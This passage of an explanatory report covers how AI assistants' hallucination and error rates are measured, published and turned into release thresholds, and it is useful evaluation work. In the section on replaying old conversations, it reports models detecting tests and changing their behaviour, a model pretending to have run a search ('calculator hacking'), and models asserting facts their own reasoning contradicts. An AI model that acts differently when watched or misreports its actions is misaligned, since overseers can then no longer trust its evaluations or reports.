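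Very rare failures require enormous samples. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which would probably not appear in a sample of 1 million. By the rule of three, a provider would need 30 million conversations without such a failure to support a rate that low. For new kinds of misbehavior, the researchers assumed their audit would reliably notice a type only if it appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, they could look for types occurring in at least 0.003% of replies, while the rule of three would have suggested a limit of 0.0004%.

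#### Several answers from one user

All these intervals assume the answers are independent, but answers to the same user often aren't. Someone who asks four questions about an obscure tax rule may get four wrong answers for the same reason. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of answers per user and r is the correlation between them.

If the 400 answers came from 100 users with four answers each, and the correlation were 0.3, the variance would be 1.9 times as large. The sample would be equivalent to about 210 independent answers, and the interval would widen from 3.3%–7.6% to 2.8%–8.8%. The provider can avoid the problem by taking one answer per user, or it can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing users from its sample, with all their answers, and recalculating the rate. Claims need the same treatment, because the claims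 in one reply tend to be wrong together.

#### Uncertainty from the grader

A corrected rate is less certain than its sample size suggests, because the provider has only estimated how often the grader makes mistakes. In the example with a true rate of 2%, if people estimate that the grader wrongly flags 4% of right answers rather than 3%, the corrected rate falls to 0.7%. If they estimate 2%, it rises to 3.3%.

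Lee and colleagues give a formula that combines both sources of uncertainty. Suppose the provider has used the grader on 10,000 answers, and people have measured its mistakes on 500 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The interval around the corrected 2% runs from about 0% to 4%. Machine-grading a million more answers would barely narrow it, since nearly all the uncertainty comes from the estimate of the false-alarm rate. If people checked 5,000 right answers instead of 500, the interval would be about 1.2% to 2.8%.

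Human grading alone can do better in this case. If people graded 600 random answers and found 12 wrong, the Wilson interval would be 1.1% to 3.5%, which is narrower than the corrected interval. Lee and colleagues show that whether a model grader improves on human grading alone depends on the true rate and on how often the grader makes each kind of mistake.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the version of the model, the software around it and the run. An interval calculated from one run does not include this variation. The problem is smaller for a sample of live answers, because they come from the version and software that users had.

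### Combining human and machine grades

Prediction-powered inference uses many cheap machine grades without letting the grader's mistakes distort the result. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 and a refined version, PPI++, in 2024.

Suppose people grade 600 random answers and find that 2.0% are wrong. The model grader flags 5.0% of the same 600, and 4.54% of another 10,000. The 600 therefore seem to contain slightly more suspicious answers than usual, so the provider should adjust the human estimate down:

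**estimate = human rate + w × (machine rate on the large sample − machine rate on the small sample)**

The weight w reflects how closely the machine grades follow the human ones. For this grader, the best weight is about one third, which gives an estimate of 2.0% + 0.33 × (4.54% − 5.0%) = 1.8%. The grader flags too much, but this largely cancels out because it affects both machine rates.

Here the margin of error falls only slightly, from about 1.1 percentage points to 1.0, the same improvement as having people grade another 200 answers. The original 2023 method sets the weight w to 1, which would have increased the margin to 1.5 points because this grader raises so many false alarms. PPI++ avoids this by choosing w to suit the grader.

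In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ performed better than the older correction when the grader was poor, but it needs human grades for each model. Lee and colleagues also point out that it can give a biased result if the human-graded answers differ from the rest of the traffic. The older correction still works in that case, provided the grader makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in both sets. A provider that can have people grade a random sample of its own traffic has good reason to choose PPI++.

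### Four sources of cases

Depending on its purpose, a provider can apply these methods to a random sample of traffic, to conversations users have flagged, to old conversations that a new model answers again, or to a benchmark.

| Source | What it can estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random traffic | Current rates for the service | Covers only models that already serve users |
| User-flagged conversations | Whether a new model repeats known mistakes | Overstates error rates and misses unnoticed errors |
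| Old conversations with new answers | Likely rates for an unreleased model | Hard to reproduce real conditions |
| Benchmarks | Differences between models on identical questions | Questions may not resemble real requests |

Only a random sample of live traffic directly measures what users receive. A provider can measure the rates early by giving a new model to a small share of users, as OpenAI did when it tested GPT-5 for excessive flattery, but those users bear the risk.

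OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update, reports tests on three sets of difficult prompts. One set resembles ChatGPT conversations that involve many facts, another comes from conversations that users had flagged, and the third contains hard medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI says the results do not show how common errors are in production. The smaller of the two new models cut errors by over 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions but by only about 30% on the other two sets, so even the relative improvement depended on the prompts.

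Testing a new model on flagged conversations can also make it look better than it is. Suppose two models are equally accurate but make mistakes on different questions. The second model will score higher on a test built from the first model's flagged mistakes, because the test contains only questions the first model got wrong.

#### Replaying old conversations

Williams and colleagues tried to predict, before a model's release, how it would behave afterward. They took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message and had the new model write the next reply. A grader then counted the problems in the new replies. After release, the researchers applied the same grader to real traffic and compared the two rates of problems.

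With this method, a model is less likely to detect that it is being tested and change its behavior, which is one of the main problems with ordinary tests. When the researchers asked a model whether conversations came from a test, it classified about 5% of both the real and the replayed conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of each group of traditional tests.

The predictions were useful but rough. Across three releases, the real rate of some type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replaying conversations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's tests on difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the predicted rates were no more accurate overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2.

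The worst prediction concerned "calculator hacking", where the model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2. To see why, they had GPT-5.4 answer its own old conversations again. The new replies should have shown the same rates as the originals, but some rates differed considerably. The researchers concluded that most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold.

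OpenAI acknowledges "significant biases" in some of the estimates it published for GPT-5.5. The sources it lists include the gap between real and replayed replies, and drift over time in users' requests and in the company's own processing and grading software. Williams and colleagues suggest that using only the most recent conversations may reduce the drift in users' requests.

Conversations that used search or other tools are harder to replay, because a web page, for example, may have changed since. For programming tasks, the researchers had another model simulate the tools' responses, with access to the original conversation and the code as it stood at the time. A model then did no better than chance at telling real sessions from simulated ones. The same approach might work for web searches, but the simulation would have to reproduce the facts on each page, or the grader would count errors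 in the simulated pages as the model's own.

There is also little evidence yet that replaying conversations can predict ordinary hallucination rates. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories, and the closest was "fabricated facts", which counts only statements that the model presents as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise. It would not include a date that the model got wrong by mistake. Even in this narrow category, they predicted 127 cases per 100,000 replies and found 322.

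Outsiders without access to private conversations can use public ones. Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with WildChat, a collection of chats that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent traffic. The WildChat predictions correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 64% of the time, which is better than chance but far from dependable.

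## Error rates reported for services in use

Outsiders can rarely sample a provider's traffic, so the best available figures for ordinary use come from the providers themselves. OpenAI published error rates for typical ChatGPT prompts in 2025, but its 2026 reports focus on how much each new model improves on difficult prompts. Independent auditors have asked assistants their own questions and had journalists, lawyers or doctors judge the answers. They often find much higher error rates than the providers report.

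### GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 on typical prompts

In OpenAI's August 2025 test on typical ChatGPT prompts with search on, gpt-5-thinking got 4.5% of its claims wrong and made a major error in 4.8% of its responses. OpenAI reported that these rates were 65% and 78% lower, respectively, than those of its older model o3.

Most ChatGPT questions went to the faster gpt-5-main, whose rates in OpenAI's chart (9.6% and 11.6%) were only 26% and 44% lower than GPT-4o's. The average ChatGPT reply was therefore probably closer to gpt-5-main's error rate than to the slower model's 4.8%. The exact average depends on how many requests each model received and how hard they were.

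The slower model made far fewer errors on public tests of factual accuracy. *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, another chart in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, shows that between 0.7% and 1.0% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong on three sets of prompts. The prompts asked about concepts, about specific things such as people and places, and for biographies of notable people. The ChatGPT test used the same model with search on and also counted claims, so the prompts or the grading must explain why its error rate was at least four times as high. Encyclopedic subjects are easy to look up, while ChatGPT users also ask about things that no reference work covers.

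For GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, OpenAI published the share of ChatGPT answers in which other models found no errors. Subtracting those figures from 100% gives the share of answers with errors:

| Model | Search on | Search off |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 6.1% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 8.8% | 12.7% |

OpenAI advertised a 30% reduction in responses with errors, measured with search on. With search off, the reduction was about 6%, so most of the gain came from finding information online or making better use of it. Turning search off roughly doubled GPT-5.2's error rate.

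These tests used the highest reasoning setting, which lets a model work longest on each answer. OpenAI ran the safety tests for its August 2026 update at the lowest settings because they represent the vast majority of ChatGPT use. A typical user of GPT-5.2 may therefore have seen more errors than the table shows.

The GPT-5.2 system card also breaks the results down by subject. With search on, OpenAI found hallucination rates below 1% in business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. The card's overall rates appear in charts, and Lyubimova, in a news article about the card, gives these figures:

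| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |

Search was probably on, since GPT-5.1's rate of 8.8% matches the rate the launch announcement gives with search on. Lyubimova describes the results as a drop in hallucinations of roughly 30% to 40%, whereas OpenAI's card describes GPT-5.2 as "on par with" its predecessors or "slightly better". The reduction is larger compared with GPT-5.1 than with GPT-5, which did better than GPT-5.1 on both measures.

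The December figures for GPT-5 differ greatly from those OpenAI published in August. The share of wrong claims fell from 4.5% to 1.1%, but the share of responses with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. OpenAI compares new models with the latest versions of old ones, so GPT-5 may have changed. But an update that removed three-quarters of the wrong claims would be unlikely to add major errors, so the test probably changed too. In the December test, GPT-5.2's share of wrong claims was 0.8%, which is 27% lower than GPT-5's. Comparing that 0.8% with the August figure for GPT-5 would make the reduction look like 82%.

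All these rates come from answers that OpenAI generated for testing, unlike GPT-5.2's 1.6% deception rate, which came from real traffic.

### Improvements on difficult prompts

In May 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026) introduced a new default model for all ChatGPT users. OpenAI reported that the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

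The announcement does not give the rates behind these percentages. A 52.5% reduction could mean a fall from 20% of claims to 9.5%, or from 2% to just under 1%. A doctor might find a model useful if its rate was just under 1% but unsafe if it was 9.5%.

Three months later, OpenAI reported that the updated GPT-5.6 Sol had reduced factual error rates by roughly another 60% compared with GPT-5.5 Instant. If OpenAI used the same high-stakes prompts and grader both times, the two updates together would have eliminated about 81% of wrong claims on those prompts, leaving 47.5% × 40% = 19%. OpenAI does not say that it did, and users could not work out from an 81% reduction alone how many errors remained.

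OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for hallucinations only on conversations that users had flagged for errors, and it warns readers not to treat the results as production rates. On these conversations, Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the mistake the user had flagged. The improvement was greatest at the fastest settings. The system card OpenAI published the next month, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), also lists flagged conversations as the only test under "Hallucinations".

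OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives absolute rates on an "internal hallucination benchmark": 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark may count misleading claims about what the model can do rather than errors about the world, so the scores may not be the share of ChatGPT answers that are false. They appear in a table of alignment tests, alongside tests of whether the model exceeds its permissions. Elsewhere, the announcement describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation", in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to make inaccurate claims about what it could do. This is probably the same test, since 12.2% is 2.9 times 4.2%.

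The published rates also changed after the launch. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) found from archived copies of the announcement that Astra's rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%, and Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back to 12.2%. Astra's rate was therefore 66% lower than Sol's in one version of the page and 79% lower in another.

Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details" about this benchmark and omits even the number of test items. That number determines how precise the result is. If each item counted once, the 95% interval around 4.2% would run from 2.8% to 6.3% with 500 items and from 3.7% to 4.8% with 5,000.

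In the same month, an outside tester gave Astra a very different score. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% on AA-Omniscience, down from 92% for Sol. This rate is the number of wrong answers as a percentage of all responses that were not correct, so if Astra had answered 60% of the questions correctly, for example, it would have answered about 20% wrongly.

OpenAI's September announcement of GPT-6 Sol and Luna has a section on factuality. Its November announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, has sections on professional work, computer use, coding and cybersecurity, but none on factuality.

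Comparable figures for other companies' services are scarce. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra leaves the hallucination row blank for Claude and Gemini. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) tests whether models answer accurately from memory, web searches, supplied documents and images, but uses prepared questions rather than Gemini users' requests. Anthropic's estimate that safeguards triggered in under 5% of Fable 5 sessions describes real use, but measures blocked requests rather than false answers.

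### Audits of news answers

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages to questions about the news.

The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31%, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated facts. Some answers had both.

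The 45% figure is broader than a hallucination rate because it includes sourcing problems, and an answer with no citation counts as a sourcing problem even if everything in it is true. Other sourcing problems, such as a citation that does not support the statement, are hallucinations under the definition used here. The share of answers with a serious hallucination is therefore probably between 20% and 45%. The distinction matters most for Gemini, which had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

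The design may have increased the number of sourcing problems. The journalists asked the assistants to use reporting from the journalists' own broadcaster where possible, which most users would not do, and this gave the assistants more chances to misattribute a statement. But the journalists knew the stories well and could catch distortions that an ordinary reader would miss.

For an earlier study, *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC asked the same four assistants 100 questions about the news. Its journalists found significant problems in 51% of the answers. Among answers that cited BBC content, 19% introduced factual errors, and 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the articles.

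OpenAI's rate of under 1% for current events is not directly comparable with the broadcasters' results, because OpenAI counted claims and the broadcasters counted whole answers. If every news answer contained 20 claims, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 18% of answers would contain an error. That is close to the broadcasters' 20%, but the match may be a coincidence. The broadcasters also tested four companies' free products several months before GPT-5.2 existed, and they counted only major accuracy problems.

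### Audits of legal and medical assistants

Companies that sell legal research tools have promoted them as a way to avoid invented cases, because the tools search a database of real cases before answering. In 2024 researchers at Stanford and Yale tested this claim in *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues). They put 202 legal questions to three commercial tools and GPT-4, and graded the answers by hand. Some questions contained a false premise, such as a wrong account of what a judge had decided.

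The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it stated the law incorrectly or cited a source that did not support its claims. By that standard, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%, and GPT-4, which had no legal database, on about 43%. Searching a database reduced hallucinations but did not eliminate them. A tool could find a real case and still misstate its holding or miss that a later court had overturned it.

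Lexis+ AI was more useful than Ask Practical Law AI, although both hallucinated on 17% of the questions. Lexis+ AI answered about 65% accurately. Ask Practical Law AI answered about 20% accurately and gave incomplete answers, which include refusals, to more than 60%. Excluding incomplete answers, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers were hallucinations, compared with about 46% of Ask Practical Law AI's.

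A later audit found much less difference between specialist tools and a general chatbot. Vals AI's *Legal AI Report* on legal research (2025) compared three specialist tools, ChatGPT and practicing lawyers on about 200 questions. All four AI products scored around 80% for accuracy, compared with around 70% for the lawyers. The specialist tools did better than ChatGPT at citing suitable authorities, which lawyers need when defending an argument in court. These results don't show how much the tools improved after 2024, because the two audits used different products, questions and scoring rules.

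A model's low error rate when tested alone may not carry over to the people who use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would. When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group.

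Part of the problem was that some participants left out important symptoms, and others did not pick out the right suggestion from those the model offered. A claim-by-claim check of the replies could give the model a good score in both cases. The models in this study are now old, but newer ones also depend on what users tell them.

Medical advice can also be harmful because of what it omits. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested 31 models on 100 real cases in which primary care doctors had consulted specialists. Depending on the model, the advice could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. Omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test, accounted for about three-quarters of the errors. A hallucination rate would miss these omissions because they are not false statements.

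### Why the published rates differ so much

The table lists the main hallucination and factual-error rates from these tests and audits. "Typical prompts" are prompts OpenAI selected to represent ChatGPT use.

| Result | Population | Unit | Search | Grader | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking: 0.7–1.0% | Public factual prompts | Claims | On | Model | Aug. 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking: 0.8% | Typical prompts | Claims | Probably on | Model | Dec. 2025 |
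| gpt-5-thinking: 4.5% | Typical prompts | Claims | On | Model | Aug. 2025 |
| gpt-5-thinking: 4.8% | Typical prompts | Responses with a major error | On | Model | Aug. 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking: 6.1% | ChatGPT queries | Responses with an error | On | Model | Dec. 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking: 12.0% | ChatGPT queries | Responses with an error | Off | Model | Dec. 2025 |
| GPT-6 Astra: 4.2% | Internal benchmark | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Sept. 2026 |
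| GPT-6 Astra: 51% | Hard factual questions | Non-correct responses | Off | Model | Sept. 2026 |
| Legal research tools: 17–33% | 202 legal questions | Responses | Legal databases | Researchers | 2024 |
| GPT-4: 43% | The same legal questions | Responses | Off | Researchers | 2024 |
| News assistants: 20% | News questions | Responses with a major accuracy problem | Product default | Journalists | 2025 |
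| News assistants: 45% | The same news questions | Responses with any significant problem | Product default | Journalists | 2025 |

GPT-5.2 made errors in 0.8% of claims but 5.8% of responses, even though the second figure counts only major errors. Error rates also depend on the prompts used, as gpt-5-thinking's rates on public tests and ChatGPT prompts show. The news assistants' rate more than doubles if sourcing and other problems are counted along with inaccuracies.

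Differences in how errors are measured can compound. Suppose an assistant gets 1% of its claims wrong with search on and 2% wrong with search off, and each answer contains 20 claims. If errors are independent, 18% of its answers contain an error with search on and 33% with search off. An auditor who tested with search off and also counted missing citations as errors could easily report an error rate above 40%. The company could advertise the 1% rate for the same assistant, and both figures would be correct.

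This explains how the published rates can all be true, but it does not show that they are. Models graded the answers in OpenAI's factuality tests, and outsiders cannot repeat those tests without the prompts. The audits are easier to examine, but their questions are not a random sample of what people ask. The rates in the table that are closest to ordinary ChatGPT use are from 2025, and OpenAI has replaced the models several times since.

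## Internal thresholds: what rate is good enough to release

The invented assistant gets 7.0% of its attempted answers wrong, and its provider has to decide whether that is good enough to release. The provider should choose a threshold before seeing the result, because a team that has spent months on a new version will be tempted to accept whatever rate it gets. This threshold applies to the whole service, unlike the confidence level above which a model should answer a particular question. The table shows four kinds of threshold, with invented figures.

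| Threshold | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute limit | Block any version that gets more than 5% of attempted answers wrong | Can block a version that is better than the one in use |
| No worsening | Block any version that makes more errors than the current one | Lets a poor service stay poor |
| Alarm on live traffic | Investigate when the daily error rate is well above normal | Reacts only after users have received the errors |
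| Stricter limit for a sensitive topic | Block any version that gets more than 1% of drug doses wrong | Needs many graded answers on that topic |

If the assistant's next version got 6% of its answers wrong, a 5% limit would block it and leave users with the current version, which is worse. An absolute limit therefore makes most sense for a first release, or when the provider is also willing to withdraw the version in use.

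A rule that each new version must be no worse than the last avoids this problem but can allow a slow decline. If the provider tolerates an increase of 0.2 percentage points per update, ten updates could raise the error rate from 2% to 4%. Comparing every new version with the same earlier version would prevent this.

The British government has published a rule for new versions of GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions from official guidance. According to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), each new version was meant to improve at least one of six qualities, including factual accuracy and completeness, without compromising the others.

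### Deriving a limit from the harm

NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. For wrong answers, the provider also needs to know how often users notice the error before acting on it. If N is the number of answers a day, e the response-level error rate, d the share of errors that users notice in time and h the share of unnoticed errors that do serious harm, then

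**serious harms per day = N × e × (1 − d) × h**

At a million answers a day, a 1% error rate means 10,000 faulty answers. Suppose a tenth of the answers are about health, where users notice fewer errors and the consequences are worse:

| | Health | Other topics |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answers per day | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Faulty answers at a 1% error rate | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Share of errors users notice in time | 30% | 60% |
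| Unnoticed errors | 700 | 3,600 |
| Share of unnoticed errors that do serious harm | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| **Serious harms per day** | **7** | **0.36** |

If the provider tolerates an average of one serious harm a day, and allots 0.7 of it to health and 0.3 to everything else, the error rate can be at most 0.1% for health and about 0.8% for other topics. A single limit of 1% would not show that health answers cause 95% of the serious harm.

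These limits depend on rough estimates of d and h. The provider can estimate d by showing users answers with known errors, and h by asking experts to review a sample of real ones. If the true share of harmful errors is ten times the estimate, the limit should be ten times stricter. How many harms to tolerate is a moral choice that measurement cannot settle. A limit of zero would mean closing the service, which could also do harm if people then turned to worse sources.

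Users may also become less likely to notice errors as a service improves. *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026), from the MHRA, Britain's regulator of medicines and medical devices, warns that people may check a device's output less once it has proved reliable. Suppose a service gives a million answers a day, and its error rate falls from 1% to 0.5% while the share of errors that users notice falls from 60% to 20%. Users would miss 4,000 errors a day both before and after the improvement.

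An error limit based on total harm also depends on the size of the service. If the number of answers doubles, the permitted error rate halves, although the risk to each user at a given error rate is the same. By the same arithmetic, a small service with 1,000 health answers a day could get 10% of them wrong and still cause only 0.7 serious harms a day. Few patients would accept that risk just because the service had few other users, so a provider should also cap the error rate per answer.

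### Telling a worse version from a better one

A rule against worsening requires the provider to detect a difference between two versions. The number of answers it must grade from each version is approximately

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which means that two equally good versions would appear to differ in 5% of tests. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

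| Current version | New version | Graded answers needed per version |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 4% | 1,100 |
| 2% | 3% | 3,800 |
| 2% | 2.2% | 81,000 |
| 0.2% | 0.3% | 39,000 |

Telling a 2% rate from a 3% rate therefore takes about 7,600 graded answers in all. With seven claims per answer and the $7.50 per claim that Niwa and colleagues paid human graders, one comparison would cost about $400,000. Stricter limits are also harder to check. Detecting a rise from 0.2% to 0.3% takes ten times as many answers as detecting a rise from 2% to 3%, even though the relative increase is the same.

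Small tests are likely to miss harmful increases in error rates. People reviewed over 1,000 question-and-answer pairs for GOV.UK Chat, according to Government Transformation Magazine's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots*. If a provider split 1,000 graded answers evenly between two versions, it would have only about a 17% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 3%.

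A provider that blocks a new version only if it is worse than the old one by a statistically significant margin can pass almost anything by grading very few answers. Requiring evidence that the new version is at most, say, one percentage point worse removes the incentive to grade few answers. If both versions have a true error rate of 2%, grading about 3,100 answers from each gives the new one an 80% chance of passing, and grading fewer lowers that chance.

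The same problem affects absolute limits. If a version makes 16 errors in 1,000 answers, its estimated rate of 1.6% is below a 2% limit, but the upper end of its confidence interval is 2.6%. A cautious provider would require the upper end to be below the limit, which here would allow at most 11 errors.

Giving both versions the same questions reduces grading, because questions that both get wrong no longer add noise. Suppose the old version gets 2% wrong, the new one gets 3% wrong, and half of the new version's errors are on questions the old one also got wrong. About 1,600 questions would be enough, although the provider would have to grade two answers to each.

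Checking several qualities at once raises the risk of blocking a good update. If a provider tests six qualities, and each test independently has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a decline, about 26% of harmless updates will appear to make at least one quality worse. The provider can use a stricter significance level for each test, but it then needs more graded answers to detect a real decline.

With enough data, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so someone still has to decide whether a difference of 0.2 percentage points matters. The MHRA argues that performance measures should be based on clinical relevance.

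### False alarms on a live service

A provider that checks its dashboard every day is likely to see some bad results by chance. If it grades 400 live answers a day and the true error rate stays at 2%, it should expect 8 errors a day on average, but some days will have many more.

| Alarm goes off at | False alarms | Chance of catching a rise to 4% on its first day |
|---|---:|---:|
| 14 errors | About 12 a year | 73% |
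| 18 errors | About 1 every two years | 34% |

If the dashboard tracks 20 topics, with 400 graded answers for each, the lower alarm setting will produce at least one false alarm on about half the days, and staff will probably start to ignore the alarms. But the higher setting takes about three days on average to detect that errors have doubled. At a million answers a day, each day of delay means another 20,000 faulty answers.

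The provider can use both settings. It could grade another 1,000 answers if it finds 14 errors, and consider withdrawing the update if it finds 18. GOV.UK Chat's monitoring is somewhat like the first step because it flags possible problems for people to review.

Real traffic produces more false alarms than this calculation suggests, because users' questions change from week to week even when the model does not. A provider should therefore set its alarm threshold according to how much the rate has varied in the past, and keep a fixed set of questions to help tell a change in the model from a change in what users ask.

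A provider also needs a plan for responding to an alarm. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished the rollout on a Friday and had recognized the problem by Sunday. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A provider that has never practiced such a reversal could take longer. NIST recommends having a plan to halt a system that poses an unacceptable risk.

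### China's numerical requirements

China has published numerical limits for generative AI services. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national committee for cybersecurity standards, sets out tests that providers should complete before registering a service with the authorities. A national standard based on it, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on November 1, 2025. The newer text, known as GB/T 45654-2025, has the same three limits and sample sizes:

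| What the tester measures | Limit | Minimum sample |
|---|---:|---:|
| Acceptable outputs | At least 90% | 1,000 questions |
| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | At least 95% | 300 questions |
| Refusals of questions the model should answer | At most 5% | 300 questions |

The 2024 document requires three separate tests of whether outputs are acceptable, one by people, one by keyword and one by a classifier, each with at least 1,000 questions. The 2025 standard combines the two automated methods into one test. It puts the 90% limit in its main text but the two refusal limits in an appendix labeled "for reference". On refusals, the main text requires only that a service decline questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal or "unhealthy" content, and answer all others.

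An "acceptable" output ("qualified" in the English translation) contains none of 31 listed risks, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination, and violations of privacy or copyright. These are mainly rules about content. Factual errors count only in some cases, so a general chatbot could score 100% even if it got the title of every dissertation wrong. The list includes "false and harmful information" and, for services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information, claims that grossly contradict common scientific knowledge. Otherwise, providers must take technical measures to reduce errors, but neither document sets a maximum error rate.

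Testers draw the questions from a bank of at least 2,000 that covers all 31 risks, so the test should be much harder than everyday use. A service that just meets the 90% limit should therefore break the rules in fewer than one in ten ordinary replies.

If the invented assistant's requests were the test questions, it would pass the over-refusal test, since it wrongly refused 2.1% of the requests it should have answered and the limit is 5%. It would fail the other refusal test because it refused only 90% of the requests it should have refused, short of the required 95%. Its provider could reach 95% by making the filter stricter, and over-refusals could rise somewhat without reaching 5%.

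The sample of 300 makes the refusal tests imprecise. A service passes with 15 or fewer wrong refusals, so one that wrongly refuses 6% of acceptable questions, which is over the limit, would still pass about 28% of the time.

### Limits published elsewhere

No major AI developer appears to have published a factual error rate that would block a release. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that it had used hallucination tests more to track progress than to block launches. It promised to start treating hallucination and other behavior problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even though it could not measure them perfectly. It gave no figure for the rate that would do so. The same month, NBC Miami reported that OpenAI described its safety evaluations as only "one part" of its deployment decisions.

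OpenAI had already set a firmer rule for severe risks in 2024, when it pledged not to release a model that its tests rated above "Medium" risk until safeguards brought the rating down. Such a rule is easier to set for rare catastrophes, where one clear demonstration can be enough to block a release, than for factual errors, which every model makes.

The British government has been open about its process for GOV.UK Chat but has not published its thresholds. The Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) says that answers in a 2023 test fell short of the highest level of accuracy that such a site demands, but does not define that level. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) calls the speed of its answers "within acceptable bounds" but does not give the bounds. By May 2026, the chatbot had handled more than 15,000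 questions in a limited release. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) reports that it performed as well as in the latest pilot, which compares it with earlier results rather than a fixed threshold.

Health services buy AI scribes, which turn recorded consultations into clinical notes. NHS England's guidance on these products, which Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS* dates to July 2026, advises buyers to ask suppliers for evidence of how often their products make errors or leave things out, and to define their own measures of accuracy. It gives an example figure for uptime (the share of time a product is working) of 99.9%, or less than nine hours of failure a year, but no comparable figure for errors. Leaving local buyers to set a limit on errors makes some sense because the same mistake may matter more in one clinic than in another, but small practices may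 lack the staff to work one out.

Ontario's purchase of AI scribes shows what can happen without a minimum accuracy score. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario examined the purchase in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find* reports that the accuracy of the notes counted for only 4% of a vendor's score, while a presence in Ontario counted for up to 30%. A product that scored zero for accuracy could in principle still have earned 96% of the points.

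The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian research group, adds that the process relied heavily on vendors' claims and did not require a live demonstration. When government staff later tested products from 20 vendors, they found at least one problem with every vendor, and more than half produced incorrect medical information. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* reports that the auditor has recommended minimum passing thresholds for accuracy, bias and security in future purchases.

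NIST recommends that organizations set "minimum thresholds" and review them before approving a system for use, and it lists confabulation among the risks this step addresses. Its guidance is voluntary and gives no figure. RiskTemplate (2026), a website for compliance templates, says NIST's framework calls for tests of confabulation rates with "defined thresholds" that must be met before release. NIST's wording is looser because it lets organizations choose both the measure and the limit.

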